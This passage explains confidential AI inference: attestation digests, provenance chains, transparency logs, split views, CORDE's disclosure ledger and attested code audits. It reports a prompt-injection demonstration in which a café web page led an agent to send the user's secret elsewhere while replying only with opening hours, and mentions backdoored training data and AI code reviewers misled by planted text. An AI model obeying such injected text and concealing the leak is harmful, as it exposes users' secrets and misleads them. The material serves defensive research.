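An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original files. If the server could load one after startup, the main weights would still have the digest d302, but users would be talking to a different model. The auditor should confirm that 4be1 either can't load adapters or checks their digests too. They should also confirm that every request passes through the filter, since the loader only shows that the filter's weights are present.

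The conclusion also applies only to connections that somebody checks, since the company could send other users to servers with no filter.

Even the same files may not always give the same answer, because other users' requests can slightly change the numerical results when a server processes several requests at once. CORDE turns on a vLLM setting that prevents this, and uses separate caches so that users can't learn about one another's prompts. An auditor who wants to repeat an evaluation exactly would need to use the company's settings, including those that control randomness.

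An evaluation of one version of a model may not apply to another. Companies often compress weights by storing them less precisely, which is called quantization. The compressed file has a new digest, and the model may behave differently. If the auditor tested the uncompressed model, a match with the compressed file's digest wouldn't show that the test results still hold.

### Evidence about how a model was made

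The digest d302 identifies the weights but not where they came from. Chantasantitam and colleagues designed PAL\*M to fill part of this gap with signed evidence about training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and use. A program in a CVM hashes the inputs, performs the operation and hashes the results. The processor then signs evidence that covers the operation's name, all the digests and, if the program used a GPU, the GPU's evidence.

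These records can form a chain. For the chat company's model, with more invented digests, it might look like this:

| Operation | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base model 1f88, training data 7ae4 | Model 90d5 |
| Quantization | Model 90d5 | Model d302 |
| Evaluation | Model d302, test data 44c0 | A score |
| Answering a user | Model d302, prompt | Reply |

A user could then confirm that the published score belongs to the compressed model that answered them. The company would have to reveal only a digest of the training data, not the data itself.

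Training data presents a technical problem because it often doesn't fit in the CVM's memory. The program has to fetch records from a disk that the host controls, usually in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M instead hashes each record together with its position in the data set and multiplies the results:

digest = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … mod q

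Here q is a very large prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so random sampling doesn't matter. Including the position lets a verifier detect a host that supplies the wrong record for that position.

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, with and without this measurement, both times inside a TEE. The measurement increased the training time from 401 to 425 minutes. For fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, the increase was at most 2.3%. The largest models are trained on many machines at once, and the researchers leave evidence for distributed training to future work. They also exclude attacks like TEE.fail, so a company with physical access to its machines might be able to forge the whole history.

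Even genuine records have limited value if nobody can examine the data. The digest 7ae4 doesn't show whether the data set contains examples that teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. If the chain starts with another developer's base model, as it does here with 1f88, the chain also doesn't document how that model was trained.

Matching digests also don't show that a model will behave safely. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with a test secret on their own confidential server. A user told the agent the secret, asked it not to send the secret to outside services, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent did so and replied to the user with only the opening hours. The server was running the intended software and model. An auditor can test for this kind of failure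 before approving d302, but can't test every web page that the agent might read.

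## Public logs and code that cannot be published

Suppose the auditor approves image a97c on Monday, and the chat company releases new versions on Tuesday and Wednesday. Users' software needs new expected values for each release. If the company supplies them, it can include the values for e05b, the version that saves conversations. It could then keep nearly everyone on a97c and send one journalist to e05b. The journalist's checks would all pass, and nobody else would encounter that version.

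In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, lists software updates among the challenges of building such services. The usual solution is to publish every permitted version in a transparency log, like the one Sigstore keeps for signatures, and have users' software refuse any server whose measurements aren't in the log.

### A log with four entries

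Suppose the chat company's log has an entry for each release, containing the version number, the boot measurement and the initdata digest. The entry for version 2.0, for example, contains c416 and 3f6d. The log hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree like the one Kettle uses for build inputs. All the digests below are invented:

```
Entry 1, version 1.8: 21ab
Entry 2, version 1.9: 7c05
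Entry 3, version 2.0: e8d1
Entry 4, version 2.1: 40f9

H(21ab || 7c05) = b36e
H(e8d1 || 40f9) = 05da
H(b36e || 05da) = f217  (root)
```

The log's operator signs the root, f217, together with the number of entries.

A user connected to version 2.0 wants to check that the log includes it. The operator sends an *inclusion proof*, here the digests 40f9 and b36e. The user's software hashes the entry to get e8d1, combines it with 40f9 to get 05da, combines b36e with 05da, and compares the result with f217. The proof stays short as the log grows, with only about 20 digests for a log of a million entries.

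The user also wants to know that the operator hasn't rewritten the log since the user's last visit. The log had three entries then, and the user's software saved its root, H(b36e || e8d1) = 6a92. A *consistency proof* consists of b36e, e8d1 and 40f9, from which the software can calculate both the old root, 6a92, and the new one, f217. If the operator had replaced entry 2, b36e would be different and no proof could produce both roots.

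Because nobody can delete an entry, version 1.8 stays in the log even if it turns out to have a serious flaw. Users' software therefore needs another rule, such as accepting only recent versions or rejecting any version that a later entry withdraws.

### Split views and witnesses

These proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs. In a *split view*, different readers see conflicting histories:

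| | Log shown to most users | Log shown to the journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 3 | The same | The same |
| Entry 4 | Version 2.1, with hash 40f9 | A version that saves conversations, with hash 9b77 |
| Root | f217 | 3e08 |

Both logs are consistent with the earlier root, 6a92, and each gives valid inclusion proofs for its own fourth entry. The journalist could discover the deception only by comparing roots with someone else.

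Witnesses make this comparison for users. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. An honest witness that has signed f217 for four entries will refuse to sign 3e08 for four entries.

The number of signatures that users require determines whether an operator can get two conflicting roots accepted without any witness signing both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If users required only two signatures, the operator could show one root to two witnesses and the other to two more, and all four could sign honestly.

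Witnesses check that the log only grows, but they don't evaluate the releases in it. An auditor still has to examine each new entry, and needs the software itself to do so, not just its digest. If the company releases a version every day, the auditor has 365 to examine each year.

### How CORDE ties a server to one log

CORDE, the confidential AI agent service described in the previous section, uses a log to track what its agent discloses. Before the agent sends anything derived from a user's data to an outside service or the provider, a separate ledger service must record the exact contents, recipient and reason. The user can read these records later.

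The ledger runs in its own TEE, but hardware attestation alone doesn't prevent a split view. The provider could start two ledgers, A and B, with identical software. The server would write its records to A, and the user would read B and find it empty. Both ledgers would pass hardware attestation because their measurements are the same.

Shiina and colleagues prevent this by giving each log an identity:

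1. When a ledger starts, it creates a new key pair inside its TEE. The public key, say 1d7c, identifies that log.
2. The operator configures the server with one ledger measurement and the key 1d7c, and the server's software then accepts no other ledger.
3. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks the server's evidence and confirms that the server is using the expected measurement and key.
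4. When the user later retrieves their records, the software accepts only signatures that lead back to 1d7c. Ledger B can't produce them.

The provider could also hide a single record. To prevent this, the ledger numbers each user's records consecutively. When a user requests their records, the ledger signs a response containing the latest number and a fresh nonce from the user. If the latest number is 5 and record 4 is missing, the check fails.

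Another server may open saved conversations while the user is offline, so the ledger holds their key and releases it only to a server that has the right measurement and uses the same log.

CORDE doesn't need outside witnesses because each user only has to see a complete record of their own data, so different customers can have different ledgers. A list of permitted server versions, however, protects the journalist only if the journalist sees the same list as everyone else. Shiina and colleagues' design doesn't cover publishing CORDE's own measurements and log key, but they suggest a separate transparency log for them.

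In the researchers' tests, all 13,402 requests that the agent sent to outside tools matched records in the ledger. The log also exposed the leak in the café demonstration from the previous section, because it showed that the web address the agent had requested contained the secret. A second agent then traced the request to the web page from inside the TEE, without revealing the secret to the provider.

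These protections assume that nobody can copy the ledger's running state or roll it back to an earlier state. An operator with physical access might be able to break that assumption, since the DDRop attack makes processors read outdated memory. The design also assumes that the provider wants to avoid leaving evidence. A provider that didn't mind leaving evidence could record its disclosures as ciphertext that only it can read.

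### What private AI services let outsiders inspect

Several large companies now run AI services designed to keep users' data from the companies' own staff. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes the shared aim as keeping data out of the provider's reach even if the provider has full administrator access to the servers. The services differ in how much of this protection outsiders can check.

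When Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it promised to let outsiders inspect the software by publishing the image of every production release and listing the measurements in a public append-only log. Users' devices would send data only to servers running listed software. Researchers can reverse-engineer the published binaries, but they can't rebuild the whole system from source because Apple has released source code for only some components. The log stops Apple from quietly sending one user to an unlisted version, provided that everyone sees the same log.

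Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests from WhatsApp. According to Meta's 2025 description, the app compares the server's measurements with a ledger run by a third party, so Meta can't change the ledger alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, reports that Meta is extending the service to its glasses, to store personal data as well as process it.

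Google is also adding storage to its service, Private AI Compute. According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026), assistants will be able to remember users across devices. This makes software updates more important, because a stored memory is exposed to every later version that can decrypt it, while a prompt that the server deletes after answering is exposed only to the version that answered it. A user who checked the server's software in September would have to rely on Google's process for approving the version that decrypts the memory in December. CORDE's rule for releasing conversation keys is one way to restrict which versions can do so.

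OpenAI has two related products. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced one of them, Private Safety Processing, in August. It looks for misuse across a business customer's related conversations, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards. The content is either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems review it, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

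The August announcement doesn't offer outsiders binaries, source code, measurements or a log. OpenAI published a white paper on the system on 22 September. Shiina and colleagues, who cite it, describe the safety signals as predefined and limited in size for each review, but say that the total disclosed over repeated reviews is an open issue. If each review can send one of eight signals, it discloses at most three bits, but 100 reviews could disclose 300, more than enough for a password. Somebody has to examine the review program to know that its signals describe only the type of risk.

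The other product, Private Inference, runs the models themselves on confidential hardware. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers on 25 November. OpenAI says customers' data stays encrypted in "attested confidential environments" whose security others can verify independently. How much they can verify will depend on what OpenAI lets them inspect.

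Anthropic has taken another approach with its enterprise safeguards. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, and alerts from automated monitoring go directly to the customer.

A small provider can do without a log. Sol pbc makes a journal application that sends work to a cloud model when the user's computer is too weak for it. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the company builds the accepted measurements into its open-source application, so it has to release a new version publicly to make the application accept a different server. The application checks evidence from the processor, the virtual TPM and the GPU, and sends nothing if any check fails. This is simpler than running a log, but the chat company would have to update every user's application whenever it changed its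 server. Users would also have to make sure that they had all received the same application, because otherwise the company could give the journalist a special copy.

### An audit that runs inside a TEE

Many companies don't want to publish their server code. Users can still check that a closed program has the measurement its developer announced, but they have to trust the developer about what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way to reduce how much they must trust the developer. Imamura works at Acompany, the Japanese company that developed CORDE.

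The design combines an attested build with an audit program that also runs inside a TEE. The audit program reads the secret source code, runs agreed tests on it, and produces hardware-signed evidence of the results. The tests could include searching the code for known bug patterns, running it on random inputs, checking a mathematical proof, or having an AI model review it.

Suppose the chat company had kept commit 4be1 secret, and that its build settings have the digest 0c3a. The user receives three pieces of evidence:

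| Evidence from | What it links |
|---|---|
| The build TEE | Source 4be1 and build settings 0c3a produced image a97c |
| The audit TEE | Source 4be1 and build settings 0c3a produced these results under these audit settings |
| The chat server | Image a97c is running |

The user's software checks the hardware signatures and confirms that the build and audit programs have the expected measurements. It then checks that 4be1 and 0c3a each appear in both the build and audit evidence, and that a97c appears in both the build and server evidence. If the company audited harmless code but built the server from commit 9c02, which saves conversations, the source digests would differ. On a confidential container, the user would also have to trace the initdata to a97c, as before.

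The user sees the audit settings and results but only digests of everything else. A digest hides a large code base well, but someone might be able to identify a short settings file by hashing every likely version and looking for a match.

The company can reuse the build and audit evidence for every server running a97c, so neither needs a nonce. But if the hardware vendor revokes the firmware version that signed the evidence, the company has to repeat the build and the audit. Unless the build is reproducible, the second build may produce an image with a new digest, in which case the company will have to replace its running servers with ones running the new image.

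The prototype covers only part of this design. Inside Intel SGX, it checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. It then produces signed evidence linking the results to the script's digest. It doesn't include the attested build or connect the audit to a running server, and Imamura reports no speed measurements.

### Who judges the audit program?

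A dishonest company could write an audit program that approves everything. Imamura therefore requires the build and audit programs to be open to inspection, either as source code that outsiders can rebuild or as published binaries. Otherwise, users would just be trusting a different supplier of reference values. One public audit program could serve many companies that keep their code secret.

Inspection shows which tests the program runs but not whether they are good enough, a judgement Imamura leaves to the user's policy. A completed proof establishes a particular property under stated assumptions, and a clean result from random testing means only that no failure occurred during that test. Neither rules out a backdoor that it wasn't designed to find. Bandit would likewise be of little use against a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils.

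The company also chooses which results to show, so it can run 20 audits and present only the one that passed. Imamura proposes that users specify in advance which audit they require. This prevents the company from choosing an easy test, but the audit program is public, so the company can still adjust malicious code privately until it passes. If the reviewer is an AI, the secret source code could also contain text written to mislead it, much as the café's web page misled CORDE's agent.

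A transparency log could publish the audit results with their dates. This would help only if the audit program had to log every run, including failures. Even then, the company could practise on a copy outside a TEE.

An audit of the source may also miss the libraries that the build adds. If it covers them, it must cover the same versions that went into a97c. Who runs the audit hardware also matters, because a company with physical access to it might forge the evidence. Imamura recommends a host that has no reason to help either side cheat, such as a large cloud provider.

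### The dispute over published source

Wilde and colleagues argue that a measurement means little to users unless someone can trace it to source code. Imamura disagrees, arguing that users care whether the program has certain properties, which an attested audit can establish without disclosing the code. Shiina and colleagues accept either published source code or an assessment by a trusted third party, and add a record of what the service discloses.

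The best argument for publishing source code is that readers can look for problems nobody anticipated. Freund could find the extra line in XZ's release archives because he had a public repository to compare them with. An attested audit would have given him only a list of passed tests. Anyone can also recheck published code when better tools appear, whereas only the owner can submit secret code to a new audit.

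But publishing code doesn't mean that anyone has read it closely, as the XZ case also shows. An attested audit at least shows that a known program examined the code. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, particularly about their models. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that weights are harder to steal if they are readable only inside the TEE.

Logging can catch behaviour that neither readers nor tests predicted, such as the café leak, but the user learns of it only after the data has leaked. The log is also complete only if the server's code records everything it sends. Shiina and colleagues wrote a tool that helps to check this, but it covers only part of their agent program and doesn't cover vLLM. The tool followed calls into outside libraries and examined 41,622 low-level statements in less than eight minutes. Logging therefore can't replace code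 review, although a secret review by an auditor might be enough.

Users wouldn't need to trust the server's code with their prompts if the server could process them while they stayed encrypted. Cryptographers have methods for this, but one system cited in *OpenPcc* generates only about 0.2 tokens per second, far too slow for a chat service.

The chat company should treat its weights differently from its code. Nobody can review weights by reading them, so users lose less when the weights are secret. Imamura suggests running a benchmark on secret weights inside a TEE and publishing the score, while an open-source server reports the digest of the weights it loaded. The company could publish the code that receives prompts, loads the model and sends data out, and keep the d302 weights secret. The auditor, not the company, should then choose the benchmark.
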